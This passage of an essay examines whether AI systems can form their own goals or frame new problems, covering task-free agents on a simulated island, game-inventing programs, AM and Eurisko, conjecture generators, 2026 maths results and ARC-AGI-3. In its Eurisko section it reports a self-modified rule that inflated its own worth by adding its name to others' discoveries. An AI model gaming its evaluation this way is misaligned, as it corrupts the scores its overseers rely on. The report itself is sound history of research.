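where $s$ is the chosen speed, up to 10, $\hat d$ is the direction of the throw and $\hat y$ points straight up. A block thrown upwards at full speed from a standing position therefore leaves at 16. If the body is rising at 10, the block leaves at 19.5, and since the height it gains depends on the square of its speed, it climbs nearly 50 per cent further. If the body is falling at 10, the block leaves at 12.5 and climbs about 40 per cent less.

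In the tests, agent 1 took 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire with its notes on the technique and 19 minutes without them. But in the task that allowed climbing, it got more objects onto the Spire without the notes, apparently because it went back to carrying them up. So an accurate note can also lead an agent to use the wrong method.

The researchers did not know about the rule that the six agents found. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had added the inherited speed when it generated the simulator's code from the researchers' general description. The idea is familiar, though, since textbooks explain that a thrown object keeps the motion of whoever throws it, and basketball players shoot from a jump. This is good evidence that an agent can investigate a question nobody gave it, but not that it can form a new concept.

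### The curious persona

The thirteen agents had no task, but they had a character. A file called SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning. It also included the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." A human actor given these instructions and a box of blocks might well start building things.

Cloos and colleagues tested this in five more runs. They removed the persona file and cut the rest of the prompt to little more than the location of the folder and the address of the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities these agents took up. The file therefore doesn't seem necessary for the variety, although five runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

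The comparison only counts which activities from a fixed list appear in the agents' final notes, and the researchers left these five runs out of their catalogue of play episodes. It therefore can't show whether the agents still made up rules or played make-believe as often.

The shorter prompt also left the memory templates in place, which gave the agents some guidance. The template for knowledge included a label for hypotheses, with instructions to note what would confirm or refute each one. Antonio Norelli, one of the study's lead authors, told Infobae that Eko has a rather scientific attitude. Some of that attitude may have come from using the template, and a run with a blank folder would help to show how much.

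According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence of the mental functions behind the behaviour in the paper before concluding that the models were playing.

### Other models left alone

The persona file alone was not enough to produce the behaviour. Cloos and colleagues gave the same file to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, which has its own default instructions, so the models alone may not explain the difference.

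Models also behave differently from one another when they have no island to explore. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each and told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten rounds, and the models could only write, store notes and message a human operator.

In all six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents took on projects. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it, and looked for bugs by reasoning through the code because it couldn't run it. In all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, the agent turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. Other agents experimented on themselves. For example, one agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next round and got it wrong. Only xAI's Grok 4 produced all three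 kinds of behaviour.

Szeider used settings that add little or no randomness to a model's choice of words, so repeated runs tend to be alike. The consistency of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting disposition than it seems, although Grok 4 varied the most even with the randomness set to zero. The prompt also described each agent as designed for continuous exploration, which gave these agents, too, a general direction.

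The program required the agent that Nachkov and colleagues built to set itself a task whenever no user supplied one, but this requirement achieved little by itself. The agent did not look at the files around it unless the prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its next choice but didn't save the advice, so the change did not last. Nachkov and colleagues suggest that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks.

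### How far to trust a language model as judge

Thirteen thirty-hour runs produced too much text for a few people to read closely, so Cloos and colleagues used language models to classify it. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities of agents that ran on the same model. To compare three Claude models, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 rate how strongly each episode showed the four signatures of play. They removed the models' names from the transcripts and instructed Claude Opus 5 to count only actions with an observable effect on the island. They don't report checking its ratings against human ratings.

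Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, on every signature. But these scores are sums over episodes, so an agent that starts more activities gets a higher total even if each activity is no more playful. The catalogue of play episodes lists about 38 per run for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5, but these counts could likewise reflect how much the agents did as well as how playfully they did it.

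The judge also had to interpret changes of goal. Agent 1 set out to place eight stones in an octagon but placed only seven, because the simulator did not allow the last position. The agent called the result a wagon wheel with an open gate, tried twice more to place the eighth stone, and then declared that the wheel had its own character. The judge counted this as a sign that the agent held its goals lightly. The agent could equally have failed and described the failure cheerfully, as language models readily do.

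Szeider found a more serious problem with ratings of this kind. He had all six models rate the same eighteen histories for signs of conscious experience, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.23, and one history received scores from 1 to 9. This doesn't discredit the activity labels, because it is much harder to judge from a transcript whether a system has experiences than whether it stacked two cubes. But it suggests caution about judgments of make-believe and playing for its own sake, which depend on interpretation. The tests of towers and throws don't have this problem, because the researchers could measure the results directly.

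### Human habits and new goals

Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This is right about the skills, since no text in the model's training data could have described a route up the Spire. But it doesn't explain where the goals came from, and nearly all of these were familiar human pastimes, such as bowling, basketball, making star maps, building memorials and writing one's name.

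The agents' surroundings seem to have determined which habits appeared. Opus 4.7 built towers when it had blocks, Nachkov and colleagues' agent wrote calculators in a folder of code, and Szeider's agents, which had only words, produced essays and research plans. People do the same things with these materials. Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation for what his agents did, and it is also the most plausible explanation for the choice of activities on the island.

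The agents on the island had no task, but people had fixed the model's weights, the six commands, the laws of motion and the terms used to describe the world to them. Some objects had names that suggest climbing, such as "Peak" and "Spire", and automatic messages discouraged the agents from stopping for good. The researchers set no success criterion for the thirty hours, however. The agents chose their activities and the steps within them, and they invented their own criteria for particular activities, such as completing a full circuit without touching the ground.

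Agent 9's game of bowling is a case of goal formation by the definition used so far, because neither the designers nor the prompt nor the island had specified it. It is a modest case, since the aim was ready-made and fitted a general instruction to carry on doing whatever the agent wanted. The game still counts even though the idea came from other people, because a child who sets up bottles in a corridor and rolls a ball at them has also borrowed the game.

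We can't tell from the island how firmly the agents held their goals. Agent 12 kept making figures for 25 sessions, but it had notes to remind it and nothing else it had to do. When the researchers assigned tasks, the experienced agents worked on those instead. To distinguish an agent's own goal from a role it is playing, an experiment would have to give the agent a reason to stop pursuing it.

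## Inventing games, conjectures and research problems

The agents on the island bowled and shot baskets, but people had invented both games. In *From games to biology and beyond*, a post for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Hassabis (2026) proposes inventing a game as a test for AI. He calls move 37 a glimpse of what AI might do, but thinks true invention would require a machine to go beyond a new strategy for Go and invent "a game as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go".

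The claim behind this test is that machines can solve problems but can't frame them. This is the hardest version of the old argument to refute, because someone who holds it can accept everything AlphaGo did and any number of other solved problems.

The rules of a game determine which moves are allowed and what counts as winning, so inventing a game is problem framing. But Hassabis's test concerns only the game, not who wanted it. If he asked a machine for a game as deep as Go and got one, the machine would have framed a new problem while pursuing a goal he had given it. The test is also slow, because people have studied Go for more than two thousand years and much of what makes it worthy of study came out of that work. Probably no game that a person has designed in the past century would pass yet.

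### Programs that invent board games

In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented several board games, and a Spanish publisher later sold two of them. *Rules and mechanics*, a textbook chapter that Browne co-wrote with Nelson, Togelius and others, calls Ludi perhaps the most successful example of automatically generated game rules.

Ludi stores a game as a tree, with branches for things like the board, the legal moves and the ways the game can end. To make a new game, it swaps branches between existing games and sometimes alters one. Programs then play the new game against each other. According to Browne, in *Evolutionary Game Design*, a filter throws out about 98 per cent of the results for serious flaws. (A game that the first player always wins would be an example.)

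Ludi scores the survivors. Sorenson and Pasquier (2010), in *The evolution of fun*, describe the score as a weighted sum of 57 criteria:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{57} w_i\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the game's score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight. One criterion is drama, which is high when the eventual winner has spent part of the game behind. Browne collected the criteria from psychology, writing on aesthetics and letters with game designers, and compared them with the scores human players gave to existing games. So Browne chose what to measure and used players' tastes to help judge which measures mattered.

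The best-known result is Yavalath. Players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. Suppose White has stones on the first, second and fourth cells of a line. Black must play on the third cell to stop White from winning, but loses if that stone makes three in a row in another direction. Browne reports that nobody had described this kind of forced move before, although designers had studied in-a-row games for centuries.

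On BoardGameGeek, a website where players rate games, Yavalath reached 99th place among more than 4,300 abstract games. Human designers built at least six new games on its central idea, that a large pattern wins and a slightly smaller one loses. One designer, Dieter Stein, had earlier tried something similar but never found rules that worked. These facts come from Browne's own award entry, in which he was making the best case he could, but rankings and published games are easy to check.

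Ludi gave its highest ranking to a different game, now sold as Pentalath. Players capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go, but the game needs no rule against repeating a position. Browne hadn't known why this would work on hexagons, and the game led him to later publish an investigation of the question, which Ludi had not formulated.

*GAVEL* (2024) searches a much larger space of games. It uses Ludii, a language in which researchers have written the rules of over 1,000 board games. The program removes part of a game's rules, and a language model trained on the other games writes a replacement. Programs then play the new game, and *GAVEL* measures, among other things, whether both sides have a fair chance, how often games end in a draw, and whether a player that plans ahead beats one that moves at random. It combines these measures with a harmonic mean, so one low score sharply reduces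 the total score. For example, scores of 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. A later system, *Mortar* (2025), also has a language model invent game mechanics, but judges them by whether stronger players reliably beat weaker ones, which is closer to what Hassabis means by depth.

If framing a problem means stating rules and a winning condition that nobody had stated before, machines have done it since at least 2007. They haven't met Hassabis's standard, because a game ranked in the top 100 on a hobby site is far from as good as Go, but almost no human designers have matched Go either. A better objection is that people chose every measure Ludi used to judge games. A human designer also starts with tastes she picked up from other players, but after twenty years she may decide that drama is overrated, and Ludi had no way to reach that conclusion.

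### AM and Eurisko

Mathematicians, too, choose what to work on partly by a sense of what is interesting. Douglas Lenat tried to write down such a sense in his doctoral work at Stanford, finished in 1976. His program AM began with about 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and some 250 rules of thumb for exploring them. It had no theorem to prove and chose its work from an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. AM ranked the tasks by the reasons for doing them and the worth of the concepts involved, then carried out the top one, which often produced new concepts and tasks.

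AM reached the prime numbers by looking for numbers with very few divisors. It already had the concept of a divisor, and one of its rules was to look at extreme cases. Only 1 has a single divisor. Numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 have two, while numbers such as 4, 9 and 25 have three. AM found that the numbers with three divisors are the squares of those with two. This connection made the two-divisor numbers more interesting, and AM then conjectured that every number is a product of them in exactly one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM also looked at numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat hadn't known about, though the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them.

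Nobody had given AM a question about primes, but Lenat had written the rule about extreme cases and set the worth of the starting concepts. The user could also influence what AM did, because it raised the priority of any task about something the user had recently mentioned. A user who recognised the primes on the screen and named them therefore helped decide what AM worked on next.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, found that Lenat's general claims about AM didn't match the details he had published. Lenat had described a simple, uniform procedure, but some of the crucial steps depended on rules that he stated only vaguely or that seemed to exist for a single discovery. If a rule's only use is to get from sets to numbers, whoever wrote the rule has supplied a good part of the discovery.

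Lenat published his own reassessment, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, with John Seely Brown in the same year. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new ones by changing the programs slightly. One program tested whether two lists were equal by checking that their first items matched, then applying the same test to the rest of each list. Without the requirement that the items match, the program only checks whether both lists run out together, and so whether they have the same length. The idea of number is a short step from that test.

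Lenat and Brown concluded that AM did well because Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a meaningful program often yields another meaningful one. On this account, much of the credit belongs to the representation Lenat chose rather than to AM's rules for judging what was interesting.

AM eventually ran out of interesting things to do, because its rules of thumb suited the concepts it had started with. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its rules of thumb, and it rated each rule's worth by the discoveries the rule had led to. One new rule quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that the rule was looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to their lists of discoverers. Four decades later, Zhang and colleagues kept their hyperagents away from the evaluator with the same kind of failure in mind. Eurisko could revise its standards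 for what to try next, but the revisions were good only as long as something outside its reach, here Lenat, judged the results.

### Conjectures that mathematicians took up

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the mid-1980s, had a narrower task than AM and more influence on mathematicians. It made conjectures about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of the dots. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs, calculated various numbers for each, and searched for inequalities between these numbers that held for every graph in the collection.

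One of Graffiti's conjectures was that a connected graph's average distance is never greater than its independence number. The distance between two dots is the smallest number of lines on a path between them. The independence number is the size of the largest set of dots with no two joined by a line. For four dots joined in a row, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average about 1.67, and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988. Other mathematicians proved or refuted many more of the program's conjectures.

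True inequalities are easy to generate, since whenever $A \le B$ is true, so is $A \le B+1$. Fajtlowicz therefore had later versions of his program keep a conjecture only if it gave a tighter bound for at least one stored graph than every conjecture already on the list. He wrote this test of what was interesting himself, as Lenat had for AM, but Fajtlowicz's test was much simpler and left less room for the user to help.

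Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, also invented concepts. It defined a number as refactorable if the count of its divisors is one of its divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 is one of them. Two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990 under another name, but Colton didn't know this when HR produced the concept. He made a conjecture about how common such numbers are, and Joshua Zelinsky proved it for all sufficiently large cases.

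The Ramanujan Machine (2021) searches for formulas for constants such as $e$ and $\pi$. It computes many candidate expressions and keeps those that agree with a constant to a large number of digits. One of its conjectures was

$$\frac{e}{e-2} = 4 - \cfrac{1}{5 - \cfrac{2}{6 - \cfrac{3}{7 - \cdots}}}$$

People have since proved this conjecture and several others. In the same year, Davies, Veličković and colleagues used a neural network to predict one property of knots from others that mathematicians had not connected with it. The mathematicians on the team stated the conjecture themselves, found that their first version was false, and proved a corrected one.

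Mathematicians have worked on computer-generated questions since the 1980s, but arguably none of these questions has made them rethink a field. Graffiti built its inequalities from quantities that Fajtlowicz had listed, and the Ramanujan Machine's designers chose the form of its formulas in advance. HR produced the concept of refactorable numbers, which it had not been given and which was new to Colton, but the numbers have remained a curiosity.

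### Who chose the problems in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. If a large share of them are correct, they are an enormous achievement in solving problems.

People chose the problems that OpenAI's model worked on. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, in an evaluation it had expanded because older benchmarks had become too easy. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* says OpenAI's team assembled the sets of unsolved problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) quotes a line of the prompt instructing the model to resolve the problem even if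 it was open. OpenAI then published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company turned the model to these problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

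The model chose how to reach the answers, if OpenAI's description of the procedure is accurate. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who considers this claim unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had versions that a computer could check.

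Parts of the release may go beyond the questions OpenAI asked. Some families include consequences of the main result, which nobody may have requested. The Riemann hypothesis implies that a certain function has no zeros with real part greater than ½, and a manuscript in the release contains a claimed proof of a weaker statement, that the function has none with real part greater than ⅞. Framing problems includes replacing one you can't solve with a weaker one that you can solve and that people will still care about. But this result was one of the few exceptions to the standard procedure, so it is hard to know whether the model or someone at OpenAI chose the weaker statement.

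Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, warning that using open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. These objections concern how OpenAI used its model. They aren't evidence that the model couldn't pose a good question, because the evaluation had it answer questions posed by other people.

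### What a mathematical benchmark leaves to people

The research organisation Epoch AI has documented its choice of problems far more fully than OpenAI has. Its collection contains 68 open problems that Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős problems, picked them from 652 that remained unsolved (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He wanted problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. He calls his choice very personal, and seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his.

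Where Erdős had left several possible questions, Bloom also chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem. Another problem asks how many colours you need to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark only accepts statements that a system can prove or disprove, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

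People frame the benchmark's problems, and the system is not allowed to reframe them. A checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the exact statement posed or its negation. This rule sensibly stops a system from proving something easy that looks like the conjecture, but it also means that a system that found and proved a more fruitful version of the question would get no credit.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in Epoch's first runs, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, with or without AI, many of them in OpenAI's October release. There is no comparable measure of whether the systems were getting better at asking questions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set of unsolved problems, which working mathematicians proposed and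 an editorial board reviewed.

Google's Cogentic, a system of agents that runs on Gemini 4, sets more of its own intermediate goals. One component assigns approaches to agents that attempt proofs, others search the arguments for errors, and the system keeps the partial results that pass. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports on six papers that Google published in November. One claims a better guarantee than Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved in 1992 for the time it takes to factor a whole number, though outsiders had yet to check the proof. Google's researchers built the system and gave it the initial prompt. Here too, mathematicians had been asking the question for decades.

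None of these accounts from 2026 includes a question that a system posed and mathematicians then took up. thezvi, who is very impressed by the October results, accepts that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures. The nearest thing is that a system's answers can affect what people ask next. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a proposed limit on how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's earlier work has inspired further developments. After a conjectured limit is disproved, an obvious next question is what the true limit is. But people can see that question for themselves, so the model gets credit only for making it urgent.

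### Research ideas from people and models

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports a controlled experiment comparing research proposals from people and a language model. Forty-nine researchers in language processing each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics. The model generated proposals on the same topics, and a program ranked them. The experimenters had a model rewrite all the proposals in one style to hide their source. Expert reviewers then rated the machine's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for the human ones.

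The machine generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Reviewers can also miss a source they aren't looking for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work behind 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing research.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper. Reviewers again scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell further for the machine's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, and the machine's advantage disappeared. An idea can look original on paper because experienced people saw that it wouldn't work and never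 tried it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the human participants, many of whom thought up their idea for the study and didn't consider it their best, and to the models, which date from 2024. More importantly for problem framing, the organisers supplied the topics and paid people to carry out the ideas. A more direct test would let researchers pick freely from a mixed list of human and model ideas without knowing the sources, then count how many of each they were still working on a year later.

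### Changing the rules as another search

In each of these cases, people had built the level above the one where the machine was inventive. That was Bundy's complaint, and Geraint Wiggins (2006) gave the idea behind it a formal treatment in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. He describes a creative system with four main parts:

- $\mathcal{U}$, a universe of all possible concepts, such as every possible set of rules for a board game
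- $\mathcal{R}$, the rules that pick out the concepts that belong to the space being explored
- $\mathcal{T}$, a strategy for getting from the concepts already found to new ones
- $\mathcal{E}$, a way of judging how good a concept is

Exploratory creativity uses $\mathcal{T}$ to find good members of the space, while transformational creativity changes $\mathcal{R}$ or $\mathcal{T}$. These rules have to be written in some language, and everything one could write in that language makes up another universe. Wiggins therefore treats transformational creativity as exploratory creativity one level up. It searches this second universe, with its own strategy and its own standard for judging the results.

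Wiggins also describes how a search can give a system a reason to change its rules, $\mathcal{R}$. This happens when $\mathcal{T}$ leads to a concept that $\mathcal{R}$ excludes but $\mathcal{E}$ rates highly. Suppose two children playing noughts and crosses run out of room, draw an extra row, and enjoy the longer game. They can judge the new game because their enjoyment doesn't depend on the old rules. AlphaGo's value estimates covered only legal positions on a standard board, so they could never have given it a reason to change the rules of Go. Ludi's criteria, by contrast, apply to any game that its programs can play.

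This answers part of Dreyfus's argument, because a program can search and change its own rules, as the hyperagents did. But Dreyfus could reply that Wiggins has restated Dreyfus's point in symbols. Dreyfus thought that nobody sorts through candidates with a specific end in view during a scientific revolution, while the top of Wiggins's hierarchy always has a standard that the search takes as given.

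Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether people have such a standard. We can describe any change of mind afterwards as a search guided by some standard, but as with reward functions, this is informative only if we can write the standard down beforehand. We can do that for Ludi, since Browne published the criteria. We can't do it for the composers of Vienna in 1913, and Dreyfus would say that there was nothing to write down. But we also can't do it for a language model that proposes research projects, because its judgement of what makes a good question came from training on an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody, including its makers, could list the criteria and their weights.

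## Experiments that could show a self-set goal or a new problem

The makers of a language model can't list the criteria it uses to judge whether a research question is good. Under one proposed test, this kind of ignorance is the sign that a machine has originated something.

### The Lovelace Tests

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001 because they thought a program could pass Turing's conversation test by trickery. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something and its designers can't explain how, even using their knowledge of its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. The machine must be able to repeat the process, so a hardware fault doesn't count.

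Whether a program passes depends on what counts as an explanation. In one sense DeepMind's engineers can explain move 37 completely, since they wrote the formula AlphaGo's search uses to pick a move. But they can't explain, in terms a Go player would use, why the networks evaluated the positions as they did. No program that runs as written can pass if the first kind of explanation is enough, while most large neural networks already pass if testers require the second. The computer scientist Mark Riedl argued in 2014 that nothing could pass, because people with the resources to build a machine could also work out how it produced its output.

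The result of the test therefore depends on what the designers can explain as well as on what the program does. Suppose a program passes because nobody can explain one of its drawings, and its designers later build a tool that traces the drawing to a few training images. The program now fails, although it has not changed. A program is also more likely to pass if its designers keep poor records.

The test also doesn't show whether a system set its own goal. The music program fails because its author can explain exactly how it came to favour one piece, yet nobody specified that piece. A chess network might pass because its makers can't explain its moves, even though its only goal is the win they defined.

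Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator asks for a kind of work, such as a story, and adds constraints in ordinary language. One of Riedl's examples requires a boy in love, an alien abduction and a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unreasonable for an average person. Each evaluator keeps adding constraints until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across evaluators. If it passes 12, 7 and 5 rounds with three evaluators, it scores 8.

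This test is a better measure of the machine, because the score doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the machine. A high score would be evidence that the machine can invent flexibly under constraints. But the evaluator chooses both the task and the criterion for success, so a machine could pass every round without forming a goal or framing a problem.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because its agents receive no instructions about the particular game they are playing. At each turn, an agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventional symbols, and kept the games' descriptive names private so the names wouldn't provide clues. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two completed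 every level.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful player completes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, then an agent no faster than the player scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs 40 actions where the human player needed 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 100 where the player needed 10 gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and the extra credit for beating the human number is capped. Testers stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. An agent that tries everything therefore scores poorly, even if it eventually succeeds.

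In March 2026 the best model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Astra reached 99.9 per cent on a second set-up, which preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. The organisers had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI, but on the second set-up Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

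The two figures shouldn't be mixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored using the standard set-up. OpenAI had already found that Sol's scores depended heavily on memory (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, from October, gives the same two scores for Astra. The like-for-like rise, from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in about six months, is still very large.

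Astra also devised compact notations for the games it played. In one game, it recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend or shorten them. These notes are evidence that a model can frame part of a problem without help, although the developers had decided the rest, including what would count as a solution.

*ARC-AGI-3* adds that, to set goals, the agent must decide what to target from its "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". By September, ARC Prize had narrowed the definition to identifying target states when rewards are sparse. The later wording fits the design better, because the developers wrote a winning condition into every level and the official prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The agent has to work out what the winning condition is, which is goal inference.

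The scoring penalises goal formation. An agent that decides to make the grid symmetrical, for example, gets no points for succeeding, and the actions it uses lower its score if it later completes the level. When the benchmark was calibrated with human participants, they received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, and a few abandoned the hard games to try more of the easy ones. The researchers excluded these sessions because the participants seemed to have misunderstood the incentive. That was reasonable for measuring how well people solve the games, but it may also have removed people who were pursuing a different aim.

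Knowing what designers tend to want helps with this kind of inference. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In a maze game, one player took a green endpoint to be the goal and headed for it before anything had confirmed the guess. Language models also made such guesses. The study compared when players recognised a mechanism with when it first operated. Among the cases where this comparison was possible, recognition came first in 4.0 per cent for humans and in between 7.3 and 11.3 per cent for five model-based systems.

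Exploration in these games can help an agent win, so it is not a sign that the agent has interests of its own either. *OPINE-World* scored about 20 points lower without the component that steered it towards actions with uncertain effects.

The benchmark could test goal formation if its organisers removed the winning conditions and the instruction to win, then recorded what agents did. Many agents would probably look for a hidden way to win, because the screen would still look like a game. ARC Prize describes the current goals as closed-ended and is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation.

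### Training a model on the past

Hassabis has suggested testing whether a model can come up with a new theory by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

A pass would count heavily against Dreyfus's claim about scientific revolutions, because general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, which earlier theories of gravity did not. How much problem framing a pass involved would depend on the training cut-off and the question. Einstein published the idea that gravity is locally equivalent to acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he argued that gravity should bend light, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would get much of the framing from him. If testers asked it to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they would supply more of it. To test problem framing, they would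 use an earlier cut-off, ask only what in physics needed rethinking, and check whether the model's answer was gravity.

Researchers have begun to build language models trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. In December 2025, a group based mainly at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models meant to let historians question the texts of a period. The earliest has a cut-off of 1913. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. They reported that an early version nonetheless contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Neither group reported a rediscovery of relativity when it released its models.

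Later knowledge can reach a historical model through a misdated scan, a modern editor's introduction to an old book, or a present-day model that developers use to teach it to hold a conversation. Testers can also leak it, because they know which clues turned out to matter and may put them in the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a leak in a different setting. While solving a puzzle from an earlier version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Its training data evidently included such puzzles.

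A small chance of leakage can greatly weaken a pass. Suppose we think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model can reach the theory unaided, in which case it certainly passes. If it can't, there is a 10 per cent chance that leaked knowledge lets it pass anyway. After a pass, the probability that it succeeded unaided is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.34$$

If the testers reduce the chance of a misleading leak to 1 per cent, the figure rises to 0.84. Asking the model about the First World War helps detect leaks, but a model that can't answer may still have been trained on a modern footnote about Einstein.

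Failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models. Researchers could instead seal a present-day model's proposals and compare them with theories published years later. Those theories couldn't have leaked into its training, but it might take decades to find out whether a proposal was any good.

### A combined protocol

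The protocol below combines precautions from existing studies with remedies for their weaknesses, and nobody has run the whole of it.

1. Give the agent no task and no character. Since any wording may suggest something, use several versions of the prompt, and be suspicious of an aim that appears under only one of them. Automatic messages matter too. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction so that an agent would stop and report when it was stuck, after which a program reminded it of its goal and told it to continue. Its average ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points. In a test of persistence, a reminder like this could produce the very behaviour the test is looking for.

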